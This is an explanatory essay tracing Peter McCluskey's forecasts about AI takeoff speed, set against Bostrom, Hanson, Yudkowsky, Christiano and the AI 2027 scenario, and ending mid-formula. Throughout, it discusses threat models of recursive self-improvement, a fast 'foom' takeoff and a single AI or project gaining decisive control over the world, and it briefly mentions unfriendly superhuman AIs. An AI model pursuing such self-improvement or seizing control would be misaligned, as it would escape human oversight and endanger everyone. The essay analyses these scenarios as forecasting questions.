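# Peter McCluskey on the speed and continuity of AI progress

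## What is the dispute over AI takeoff, and where does Peter McCluskey stand?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who have thought hard about it disagree on whether it will last days, years or decades, and on whether AI will improve steadily or in a sudden leap. Peter McCluskey, a stock market investor, has written about these questions for more than a decade. His answers fall between those of the best-known pessimists about AI and those of most economists.

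On the Effective Altruism Forum, McCluskey describes himself as a stock market speculator who has long been involved in "transhumanist and related communities", meaning people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. The archive of his Bayesian Investor Blog runs from 2005 to 2026. Much of it is unrelated to AI, including book reviews, comments on markets and posts about research on nutrition and ageing. He also posts on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. In *New blog* (2006) he announced that he had started writing for Overcoming Bias, the group blog where the best-known argument about takeoff began two years later.

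McCluskey likes to put numbers on his opinions, even on questions that most writers would leave vague. In *Predictions* (2018) he said he wanted to encourage people to make long-term, quantitative forecasts. In *IABIED* (2025), his response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he is "60% confident" that the path to safe AI involves a focus on corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He also invests in AI, and writes in the same post that his "AI-heavy portfolio" rose almost 20% in September 2025. This gives him a strong reason to predict the pace of AI correctly, though he also profits if progress is fast.

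### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often mix up three questions. The first is when AI will match humans across most mental tasks, a milestone researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is how long AI will then take to become artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. The third is whether AI's abilities will follow their earlier trend along the way or jump well above what it predicted, which is called a discontinuity.

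A forecaster can combine almost any date for AGI with almost any estimate of how long superintelligence will take to follow. One person might expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, while another might expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence only after ten more years of hard work.

People have most trouble separating how long takeoff lasts from whether it is continuous, because continuous progress can still be very fast. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose an AI starts with an effective IQ of 0.1, and the figure triples every year. After four years it is about 8, and hardly anyone outside the field cares. After six years it is 73, still below the human average of 100. One year later it is 219, higher than any human score, though the growth rate never changed. In a discontinuity, the AI might instead go from 8 to 219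 in one year, making three years of progress at the old rate. IQ is a poor scale for this, and the numbers only illustrate the shape. Because nobody can reliably measure general ability, the two cases would be hard to tell apart as they happened, and the seventh year of steady tripling would feel like a jump to almost everyone.

A jump can also happen without any takeoff. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. It transformed Go but had little effect on most of the economy.

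The arrival date of AGI depends somewhat on whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if AI speeds up research gradually, some of the speed-up comes before AI reaches human level. For research of a given difficulty, a gradual takeoff therefore brings AGI sooner than a sudden one, so a gradual takeoff is no reason to expect a long wait.

Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures it from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. If the figure were 10^31, he would put the probability of a takeoff in under one year at about 40%, and in under three years at about 70%. He models AI progress as gradual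 throughout, but still gets a takeoff that most people would call abrupt. He expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, unless people choose to go slower.

### Bostrom's three classes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised his chapter on takeoff for an online reading group. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence:

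| Class | Duration |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

He reasons about which class is likely with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because its new abilities would attract money and attention. He expected the AI itself to supply most of the effort after a later point, which he called crossover. The process would then be recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

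Some arithmetic, with recalcitrance held constant, shows why this loop matters so much. If a fixed team of humans does all the work, ability rises by the same amount every year. If the AI does the work, and its effort grows in proportion to its ability, then ability doubles at regular intervals. If a better AI also attracts money to run more copies of itself, so that total effort grows with the square of its ability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. No real process reaches infinity, and rising recalcitrance could flatten any of these curves. The result depends heavily on how effort and difficulty change as the AI improves, and nobody had measured either when Bostrom wrote. None of these curves contains a jump. A discontinuity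 from recursive self-improvement also requires a threshold, below which the loop barely works and above which it accelerates rapidly.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low because, for instance, a newly capable AI could read the whole internet or run on much more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but did not rule out a slow one. Grace was unconvinced, and used Google to illustrate the difficulty of reaching crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% better, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to have much effect. A comment on her summary added that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so unread text could not set off a sudden surge. This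 has since proved true of large language models, which were trained on vast amounts of online text while still well short of human ability.

McCluskey's own *Book review* (2014) of *Superintelligence* called Bostrom's probability for a takeoff of days "implausibly high".

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The argument was already six years old when Bostrom wrote. It began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length, with guest posts from James Miller and Carl Shulman. According to LessWrong's page on the debate, the two debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the exchange as a book. According to its foreword, the central issue is how fast an AI with general intelligence could make itself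 more capable, and a very rapid rise is nicknamed "foom".

In its strict sense, foom is a takeoff lasting days or less, driven by an AI improving itself. Some writers also use the word for takeoffs lasting weeks or even months. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that needs very little computing power, a "brain in a box in a basement", and the system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent before the rest of the world can react.

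Yudkowsky's argument started with human brains, which have driven technological progress so far while staying about the same themselves. Once an AI can rewrite its own thinking, the researcher improves along with the technology. He expected this feedback loop either to fizzle out, as each improvement failed to yield the next, or to explode. Progress would stay at a moderate pace only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he thought very unlikely. He also argued from evolution. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees yet are vastly more powerful, which suggested to him that general intelligence has a critical threshold. The first project to cross it could surge ahead of the others.

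In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine minds running a million times faster than human ones. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and live through the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in under 21 hours. He found it absurd that such minds would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. This is a good argument that progress becomes very fast once such minds exist, but it doesn't establish how suddenly they arrive, which is what much of the later dispute has been about.

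Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people invent and improve many things over decades, each invention makes others possible, and industrialisation can't be dated to a single moment. Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Hanson's 2014 restatement that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". On this view, a single project would have to outdo the rest of the world in thousands of separate areas at once. Hanson also asked why the argument for an explosion should apply to AI and not to earlier tools that help people build better tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed a rapidly self-improving set of computer tools decades before, and no explosion followed.

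The two men were arguing about what intelligence is as much as about how fast AI would progress. If a few deep insights can raise an AI's performance at nearly everything, one laboratory could plausibly get far ahead of everyone else. But it is hard to see how that would happen if ability consists of many separate skills, because each laboratory would then depend on what the others invent. Hanson's position still allowed for rapid growth. In his models of an economy run by emulated human brains, output doubles within months.

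Developments have counted against both sides. Hanson expected AI to begin with emulations of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. *Foom & Doom 1*, which defends something close to the foom scenario, concedes that most AI safety researchers now rate that scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual view in 2018 without relying on brain emulation. He predicted that world output, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Annual growth would pass through about 19% on its way from 3% to 100%. He argued mainly that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so its effects on the world will appear early. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three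 chance.

Christiano called this "slow takeoff", which has caused a lot of confusion because a transition of several years is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no warning at all in economic output. He argued that regulators could keep useful AI out of the economy for years but would have no such control over an AI dangerous enough to destroy the world.

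In a takeoff of days, people would have to finish their safety work beforehand, without testing it on anything close to the real system, and whoever built that system first might control the outcome. A takeoff of years would allow time for warnings, experiments and laws, but it would also leave many companies and governments pursuing different aims.

The dispute continues, with some new participants. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Its opponents, who hold that AI is a "normal technology", expect much slower change.

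### McCluskey between the camps

McCluskey has doubted a takeoff of days or weeks since at least his review *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), and he still rejects what he calls "MIRI's version of foom". But in *IABIED* he predicts a takeoff fast enough that the view of Yudkowsky and Soares "won't end up looking foolish, but will look overconfident". He therefore expects a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

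McCluskey expects much faster economic growth than most economists do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of predictions, asked several groups how AI would affect the US economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including academic economists, expected annual growth of 2.5%. McCluskey took part as a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he explains that his median for 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year. An economy growing at 2.5% a year takes about 28 years to double, compared with two and a half years at 32%.

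Growth is an imperfect measure of takeoff because it also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The economists did give a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Still, adoption alone can hardly explain a gap this wide. McCluskey's figure lies between Christiano's 19% and 100%. It implies a world that is changing very fast, but where people would have years rather than days to respond.

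## Why did he expect a slow or moderate takeoff before large language models?

McCluskey made his early case in two posts three days apart in July 2014. His review of *Superintelligence* praised much of the book but called Bostrom's discussion of takeoff speed "disappointingly philosophical". He complained that Bostrom neglected the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from a theory of the case at hand. McCluskey thought this record was usable because people know something about how intelligence evolved and how quickly various kinds of software improve.

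Bostrom took seriously a winner-take-all outcome, in which one project or AI gains enough of a lead to control the future. McCluskey thought this less likely, and wrote that takeoff speed was "pretty much the only cause" of their disagreement about it. He wanted more thought about worlds with many superhuman AIs, and asked how humans could bargain for "a habitable niche" if those AIs were unfriendly. Bostrom also expected that governments could identify the most capable AGI researchers. McCluskey was more pessimistic about this, and answered that Tim Berners-Lee had created a global hypertext system while the field's leading researchers barely noticed him.

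He already had a specific reason to doubt a takeoff of days. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, his 2013 review of a book of essays, he argued that an AI would have to wait for experiments just as people do. Two contributors, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, thought this a minor obstacle, since companies complain about the shortage of researchers but never about how slow natural processes are. McCluskey replied that complaining about those processes doesn't make them faster. He added that a sensible company would spend money on whichever bottleneck was cheaper to relieve, so both would tend to limit it at the same time. He did not dispute that intelligence could increase a thousandfold over a century.

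### Many comparisons instead of one

McCluskey made his fullest early argument in the companion post, *AGI Foom* (2014). Yudkowsky had complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes one favourable comparison and ignores the rest. McCluskey responded by using as many comparisons as he could find. He cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which found that people who drew on many ideas did better than people with one big idea. He had also learned from the stock market to distrust any model in which a single number determines the answer.

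For each case, he wanted to know whether progress had come from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether further effort had brought diminishing returns. A sudden takeoff is most plausible if progress comes from a few big insights and the returns to further effort increase.

He gave most weight to data compression, which several AI researchers treat as a rough stand-in for intelligence because a program must find the patterns in a file to shrink it. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, the best programs improved by 20% in the first seven years but by less than 2% in the four years between the last two records. McCluskey concluded that nobody should expect anything close to increasing returns. This evidence is weaker than he thought, because every file has a size below which no program can compress it. Gains must shrink as programs approach that size, whether or not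 intelligence has a similar limit.

Next he ranked the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. The rise has been steady, which suggested to him that many small changes in how people think had produced it. He also used Katja Grace's survey of progress in six areas of software. The time programs needed to solve a standard type of logic problem fell by 19% a year between 2007 and 2011, and the gains were speeding up. Older and poorer data, however, showed faster progress followed by a slowdown. Chess programs improved about as much through better software as through better hardware. They improved in irregular steps, none of them large compared with fifty years of progress.

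McCluskey cautioned that the number of people writing software had probably been growing exponentially too, so one would expect exponential progress in a typical field if returns to effort were neither clearly rising nor clearly falling.

Economic history gave him a less definite answer. Hanson had described it as long stretches of steady exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate. McCluskey estimated that takeoff would last a few years if AGI caused the next shift. He thought it more likely, on Hanson's model, that emulations of human brains would cause the next shift and AGI the one after. Takeoff would then be fast in calendar time but would feel like more than a decade to the fastest emulations. He preferred to measure it by the emulations' experience of time because a leading project gains little advantage if its rivals think just as quickly. Yudkowsky wanted to use rarer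 events as comparisons, such as the first self-copying molecule and the origin of language. McCluskey agreed that these might be better in some ways, but he couldn't infer a takeoff speed from them.

None of this evidence tests Yudkowsky's feedback loop, in which the researcher improves too. McCluskey answered with two cases in which a general ability had improved itself. Sexual selection improved the way evolution selects for intelligence, and scientists used scientific methods to find better ones, such as randomised trials. Neither led to anything like foom. But both loops ran at the pace of human or animal lives, so they are weak evidence about a loop that runs at the speed of software.

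He also considered Bostrom's scenario in which an AI contains a general reasoner alongside many specialised techniques. The reasoner improves unnoticed while the specialised techniques still outperform it, then overtakes them, so the AI's ability appears to jump. McCluskey thought this unlikely, partly because he guessed that general-purpose software is harder to speed up than specialised software. That guess now looks wrong, since general-purpose language models have replaced specialised programs for most work with text. But they improved visibly over several years, unlike the reasoner in Bostrom's scenario.

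He concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that takeoff would be moderate, though he expected a one-time shift to faster growth when software reached human level. He also expected early AGIs to have uneven abilities, so humans or less general software might find a critical weakness. An AI only somewhat better than people on average would need to improve a great deal before it could conquer a world containing humans and other AIs nearly as capable.

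### Partial agreement with Hanson

Much of this resembles Hanson's position, but McCluskey did not fully share it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicted that brain emulations, or "ems", would arrive long before any other kind of AGI. McCluskey responded in *AGI Timelines* (2016) that he mostly agreed with Hanson's arguments against an intelligence explosion but wanted to discourage people from "having strong confidence in them".

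McCluskey was most suspicious of Hanson's argument about hardware. Hanson had observed that algorithms improve at about the same rate as computers get cheaper, and inferred that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. Hanson cited only a survey by Grace, who took no position on the cause, and McCluskey pointed out that a third factor could be causing both trends. He gave Hanson's claim less than a 50% chance of being right. Hanson had 14 other reasons for doubting an explosion, and McCluskey thought most of them were probably true but hard to weigh.

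McCluskey and Hanson disagreed more about timing. Hanson had asked experts how far their subfields of AI had come, and extrapolated from the median answer. McCluskey thought this was reasonable if AGI requires success at many separate tasks, such as vision and language, but less so if the subfields are rival methods. One good method can make the others obsolete, as neural networks were already doing to genetic algorithms.

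Hanson also expected AI progress to slow relative to economic growth once ems ran the economy. McCluskey expected ems to speed up AI progress because they would be smarter than people. He started from economist Garett Jones's estimate that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50%. AI research presumably depends on intelligence more than truck driving does, so smarter ems might more than double the rate of AI progress. This is a mild form of the feedback Yudkowsky described. McCluskey gave Hanson "maybe a 15% chance" of being basically right about when other AGI would follow ems.

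Two months later, in *AI Phase Change?* (2016), McCluskey considered J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that AI progress had accelerated about a decade earlier, when research shifted from universities to industry. He thought it quite likely that something important had happened, and that AI had begun to affect people's lives faster. He was less sure that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster. He compared this to hypertext, which spread at a "nearly foom-like rate" in the early 1990s. The internet had let people launch a global system by giving away a small amount of code, but the software was hardly more powerful than before, apart from the benefit of having more users.

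### Computing power as the bottleneck

By December 2017 he had moved closer to Hanson on hardware. In *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), which opens with a warning about its "annoyingly uncertain conclusions", he was "something like 60% confident" that the availability of computing power would be the most important factor in the speed of takeoff. If hardware is the bottleneck, an AI can't get much smarter until somebody builds more hardware. He therefore suspected that AI would go from human level to superintelligence at a speed Bostrom would class as slow or moderate.

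He drew first on the history of algorithms. Where algorithms had improved as fast as hardware, he thought this was probably because cheaper computing let people test more ideas. He also suspected that such cases were unusual, because researchers seldom study progress in fields where it has stalled. He listed several fields, including sorting, database queries and file compression, where he believed better algorithms had come to matter little compared with better hardware.

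AI researchers gave him more evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had named four things that once held them back:

- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small. McCluskey could infer little from this.
- Computers were millions of times too slow, which he counted as clear evidence for hardware.
- Researchers set the networks' starting weights badly. He counted this as mild evidence for the importance of ideas.
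- They used the wrong non-linearity, the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. He took this as weak evidence for hardware, because theory had delayed the discovery of the better function and still couldn't easily explain why it worked. Trial and error had done better than theory, and trial and error requires computing power.

He added that leading researchers probably overrate their own ideas, and so understate what they owe to hardware.

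McCluskey also drew on evidence from brains. Across species, scores on the best IQ-like tests rise with the logarithm of brain size, so each equal step up in ability needs a brain several times larger. In most mammals, the mass of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons raised to the power 1.6, so ten times as many neurons need about forty times the mass. Primates evolved a more efficient cortex, in which ten times the neurons need only ten times the mass. Without it, an animal with as many cortical neurons as a human would apparently need a body the size of a whale's. Gorillas and orangutans forage and feed for eight or nine hours a day, about the most a primate can sustain, yet their brains are smaller than the primate pattern predicts. McCluskey inferred that evolution had long favoured the largest brain a primate could feed. If so, good general algorithms had probably evolved early,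 and later evolution mostly added hardware.

McCluskey relied on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans outdo other apes mainly by building on each other's knowledge. This would explain why humans have more power over other apes than their brain size can account for. Accumulated knowledge also brought in the extra food that a bigger brain requires. On this account, humans run much the same general-purpose algorithms as chimpanzees, which removes Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden improvement in those algorithms.

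I think this argument changes where the threshold is more than it shows that there isn't one. If a modest change in social learning was enough to start the growth of human culture, a modest change in AI might also have very large effects, particularly because AIs can copy what they know to one another. McCluskey partly allowed for this, since he expected human-level AGI to need some "add-on modules" comparable to those that helped early humans share knowledge.

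### AlphaGo Zero

Two months before McCluskey's post, DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero, which seemed to support the opposite view. It learned Go entirely by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his view and against Hanson's. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, the kind of expertise Hanson thought essential, and played better without it. It also had a simpler design than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in two years, without recursive self-improvement.

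McCluskey answered that somebody could have found AlphaGo Zero by trial and error "given ML knowledge from 2015 and hardware from 2020". That is a fair reply, but the program appeared in 2017, so even by his account DeepMind's insight produced it about three years sooner.

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, McCluskey wrote that over the previous two years he had become "substantially more confident" in Hanson's side of the older dispute about chimpanzees, again because of Henrich. Three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have much better general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that human brains mature more slowly, and in Henrich's own figures adult humans are ahead in many categories, though not all.

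DeepMind soon adapted its program to chess, where it beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In the same comment thread, a commenter called gjm estimated that DeepMind's machine had around 5,000 times the processing power of Stockfish's. By this very rough calculation, Stockfish might have improved by about as much on the same hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, returned to the thread after the language model GPT-3 appeared. He saw the same pattern of a simple, general design with enormous computing power, and later judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. This favours Yudkowsky on the power of simple designs and McCluskey on the need for hardware. A lead of a year or two is also far less than a single project would need to outpace the rest of the world.

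### The 2017 estimate

McCluskey then used the hardware argument to estimate a date. He took the middle three of several published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which ran from 10^16 to 10^22 operations per second. He then considered when an organisation would be willing to pay for that much. A government certain of success might pay nearly $100 million an hour, but since nobody could be certain, he expected buyers to wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million.

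| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Cost per hour at 2015 prices | $1,000 | about $1 million | $1 billion |
| Date when affordable | more than a decade before 2017 | about 2017 | 2063 |

The last date is a rough upper bound. A fall from $1 billion to $100,000 is four tenfold drops. If each takes 12 years, the slowest rate he considered realistic, the fall takes 48 years, from 2015 to 2063. In the middle case, the price only had to halve to reach the $500,000 he assumed, so his answer was close to the year he was writing.

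McCluskey did not expect affordable hardware to produce AGI at once, because training an AI takes much more computing than running it. He compared training to raising a child. Infants see plenty of examples of walking and throwing, yet take years to master these skills. He suspected that their brains spend many hours a day, much of it during sleep, building general models of the world. He guessed that an AI would need one to three years of human-equivalent computing to match most abilities of a five-year-old. Developers might need anywhere from tens to thousands of such trials to find a system that would go on to match an average adult. They would run only a few at first, then more in parallel as costs fell. He estimated that the whole process would take 10 to 30 years.

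Counting from 2017, that gives 2027 to 2047, which fits his conclusion that the yearly probability of AGI would peak in the mid to late 2030s. Adding 30 years to 2063 gives 2093, and he wrote that if AGI had not arrived by 2100, his approach would have been mistaken. He also set a lower bound of about five years, because he thought AI researchers would probably notice if AGI were closer than that. He was disappointed that the exercise had not helped him decide how urgent AI safety was.

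### How the hardware forecast turned out

McCluskey predicted prices using the experience curve, the tendency of manufacturing costs to fall as a product's total output grows, so he needed a forecast for shipments of AI chips. Nvidia's recent sales to data centres and carmakers suggested growth of between 15% and 100% a year. He was tempted to treat 15% as the minimum, but shipments of ordinary processors had grown by only about 15% a year while they drove Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. He therefore made 15% roughly his median, and concluded that "a fair amount of the recent Nvidia growth is due to fads".

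This was much too low. Nvidia's revenue grew about 47% a year, from $9.71 billion in the fiscal year when he wrote (NVIDIA, 2018) to $215.9 billion eight years later (NVIDIA, 2026). At 15% a year, it would have reached only about $30 billion. Growth has not slowed since. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026) reports data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to July 2026, up 117% on a year earlier.

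Revenue can be a misleading guide to the number of AI chips, because the chips have become more expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the growth in performance per chip at about 1.6-fold a year. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the number of chips has grown by roughly 44% a year. Over eight years, that rate would multiply the number by 18, whereas McCluskey's median implied a threefold increase.

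His price forecast was much more accurate. He expected the cost of AI computing to fall about tenfold per decade until at least 2030. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, which is tenfold in a little over eight years. But his method is doubtful. If 15% growth in shipments cuts prices tenfold in a decade, then 44% growth should cut them tenfold in about four years, and prices haven't fallen that fast. Perhaps this is because AI chips are made in the same factories as phone chips and many others, so manufacturers' total experience grows much more slowly than sales of AI chips.

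McCluskey's more serious error was to assume that developers would mostly wait for computing to get cheaper. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while cheaper hardware accounts for growth of only about 1.3-fold a year. Companies must have supplied most of the rest by spending more. Some now spend about as much as he thought anyone would. One data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Spread over four years, that is about $1 million an hour before electricity, which is the top of his range, though such a site also does much besides training.

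His guess about training holds up better. At 10^19 operations per second, one to three years of computing is about 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. So by his middle figure, at least one company could run a full trial within eight years of his post. He expected AGI to take tens to thousands of such trials, but his estimate of 10 to 30 years also assumed that the supply of chips would grow slowly. Supply has grown faster than that, so the same reasoning implies an earlier date than the mid to late 2030s.

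The error weakens his case against foom less. Developers have needed enormous amounts of hardware to make progress, which is evidence against a small team building a superintelligence in a basement. It is less clear how much hardware would limit an AI that had already reached human level, because that depends on how much computing power a human-level mind needs, the figure he was least sure of. The Anthropic data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 7 × 10^20 operations per second. On his middle estimate it could run 70 human-level minds, too few to transform AI research within days. On his lowest estimate it could run 70,000, and on his highest it could not run even one.

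## How have his forecasts changed as language models improved?

In June 2024, McCluskey came to expect a faster takeoff after reading an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Before that, he had been unsure how much self-improvement would speed up AI progress and had expected growth in computing power to slow.

### Uncertainty from 2018 to 2023

In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), McCluskey reviewed a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler suggested building advanced AI out of many services with narrow goals, such as machine translation, instead of one general-purpose agent. Some services would help researchers design better ones, so each improvement could speed up the next without any AI rewriting its own code. McCluskey didn't know whether this would be slower than a single self-improving agent. He guessed that human checks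 might delay a cure for cancer by hours to months. He also advised safety researchers not to imply that anyone knew which method was faster, partly because AI developers might be tempted to try the more dangerous one.

The feedback loop that has since developed looks more like Drexler's than Yudkowsky's. AI agents do research tasks for a company's staff, who use the results to build the next model. But the models doing this work are far more general than the services Drexler described.

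At the end of 2019, McCluskey thought AI progress was almost guaranteed to slow over the next few years, because the previous seven years' growth in AI researchers' use of computing power was "obviously unsustainable" (*Another AI Winter?*, 2019). But he put the chance of a clear decline in AI over about five years at only 10%, and was willing to bet that researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. He also thought that future booms and busts would be shorter and stay closer to the long-term trend, because companies get faster feedback than universities.

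He would have won the bet, but he was wrong about progress. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that after 2020 this growth slowed to about fivefold a year, which was still enough to take language models from a curiosity to a major industry.

When McCluskey graded his five-year predictions from 2018 in *5 Year Predictions* (2023), he found that he had overestimated progress in self-driving vehicles and slightly underestimated Nvidia's revenue. He had given a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of US truck drivers by 2023, and the same chance that an ordinary buyer could get a self-driving car for under $100,000. Neither happened. Scott Alexander, whose list he was answering, had given them 10% and 30%. Nvidia's 2022 revenue was almost $3 billion above the $24 billion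 top of McCluskey's range. He blamed unexpectedly high inflation, which explains most of that miss.

In the same post, he made a cautious forecast for 2028, giving a 12% chance that AI would directly cause a visible bump or dip in economic growth, unemployment or inflation, or 20% if interest rate futures also counted. By November, in *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023), he was predicting that within a decade the average worker would be able to delegate 90% of their tasks to AI.

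He thought AI's planning would lag behind its other reasoning. Few animals plan more than a few days ahead except by instinct, and children take years to learn how, which suggested to him that planning is hard. Language models learn mostly by observing patterns in text, whereas children also act on the world and see what happens, so he expected the models to be worse at working out causes. He judged that AI planned like a two-year-old but was closer to a four-year-old at other kinds of reasoning. He therefore leaned towards expecting a substantial period in which AIs had mostly human-level abilities but were too short-sighted to cause a major disaster on their own. He hoped that AI assistants would speed up safety research for more than a year of that period.

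### Why he expected a faster takeoff in 2024

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner attributed AI progress to three things. Companies were increasing physical computing power nearly fourfold a year. Algorithms were becoming twice as efficient about every eight months. Developers were also "unhobbling" models, his term for finding ways to use abilities the models already had, for instance by letting them reason step by step before answering. He projected that AIs would take over much of AI research by late 2027. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers, and algorithms would improve at least ten times as fast.

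McCluskey disputed much of this in his review, also called *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected fewer than millions of automated researchers. He suspected that efficiency gains came partly from a burst of discoveries between 2019 and 2022 and might already be slowing. He thought calling GPT-4 the equal of a smart high-school student overstated its long-term planning "by about five orders of magnitude".

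At first, he expected this weakness to delay automated researchers. On a closer reading, he found that Aschenbrenner's argument depended less on planning than he had thought. AI research needs "some specialized brilliance", but an AI can speed it up without matching people at everything else. McCluskey concluded that a year of tenfold algorithmic progress was believable, and that further progress would then depend much more on computing power. He was unsure to what extent smarter AIs would speed up chip production.

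Aschenbrenner moved McCluskey "modestly" towards Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast takeoff. McCluskey noted the irony, since Aschenbrenner's picture was closer to Hanson's, in which an intelligence explosion is a fairly predictable result of long-running trends.

A year of algorithmic progress at ten times the normal speed would produce ten years of ordinary progress, which is 15 doublings at one every eight months. The same hardware could then do about 33,000 times as much work. If this applied to running AIs as well as training them, a data centre that could run 70 human-level minds at the start of the year could run more than two million by the end. Diminishing returns would probably make that figure much smaller. Even so, if algorithms can improve this quickly, a shortage of chips, the centre of his 2017 argument, gives much less protection against a fast takeoff. In the same review, he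 concluded that a simple pause on larger training runs would slow AI progress by only about a third.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

McCluskey gave his clearest estimate of takeoff speed in *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025). In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human programmers, arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows in 2028. McCluskey wrote that since mid-2024 he had expected a "mildly superhuman coder" around 2029. His mean estimate of the time from there to superintelligence was about three years, which would put superintelligence at roughly 2032.

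McCluskey reached the 2029 date by combining many measures of progress. AI 2027 relied quite heavily on a paper by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which measured how long a task an AI can complete. McCluskey said the paper had little effect on his own dates because he was already combining many measures. He also pointed out that such dates were not new. In 2009 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had named 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as his average estimate.

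McCluskey's 2029 forecast is for a superhuman coder, which could still be worse than most people at many other tasks and might arrive years before AGI. In his 2017 forecast, the yearly probability of AGI peaked in the mid to late 2030s, but the difference between the two dates doesn't show that he brought his AGI forecast forward by six to ten years. For the same reason, his estimate of three years from superhuman coder to superintelligence is not an estimate of takeoff from human level. If AGI arrives between the two, going from AGI to superintelligence takes less than three years.

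For some of his reasons, McCluskey linked to a LessWrong post titled *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's law comes from computer design. It gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

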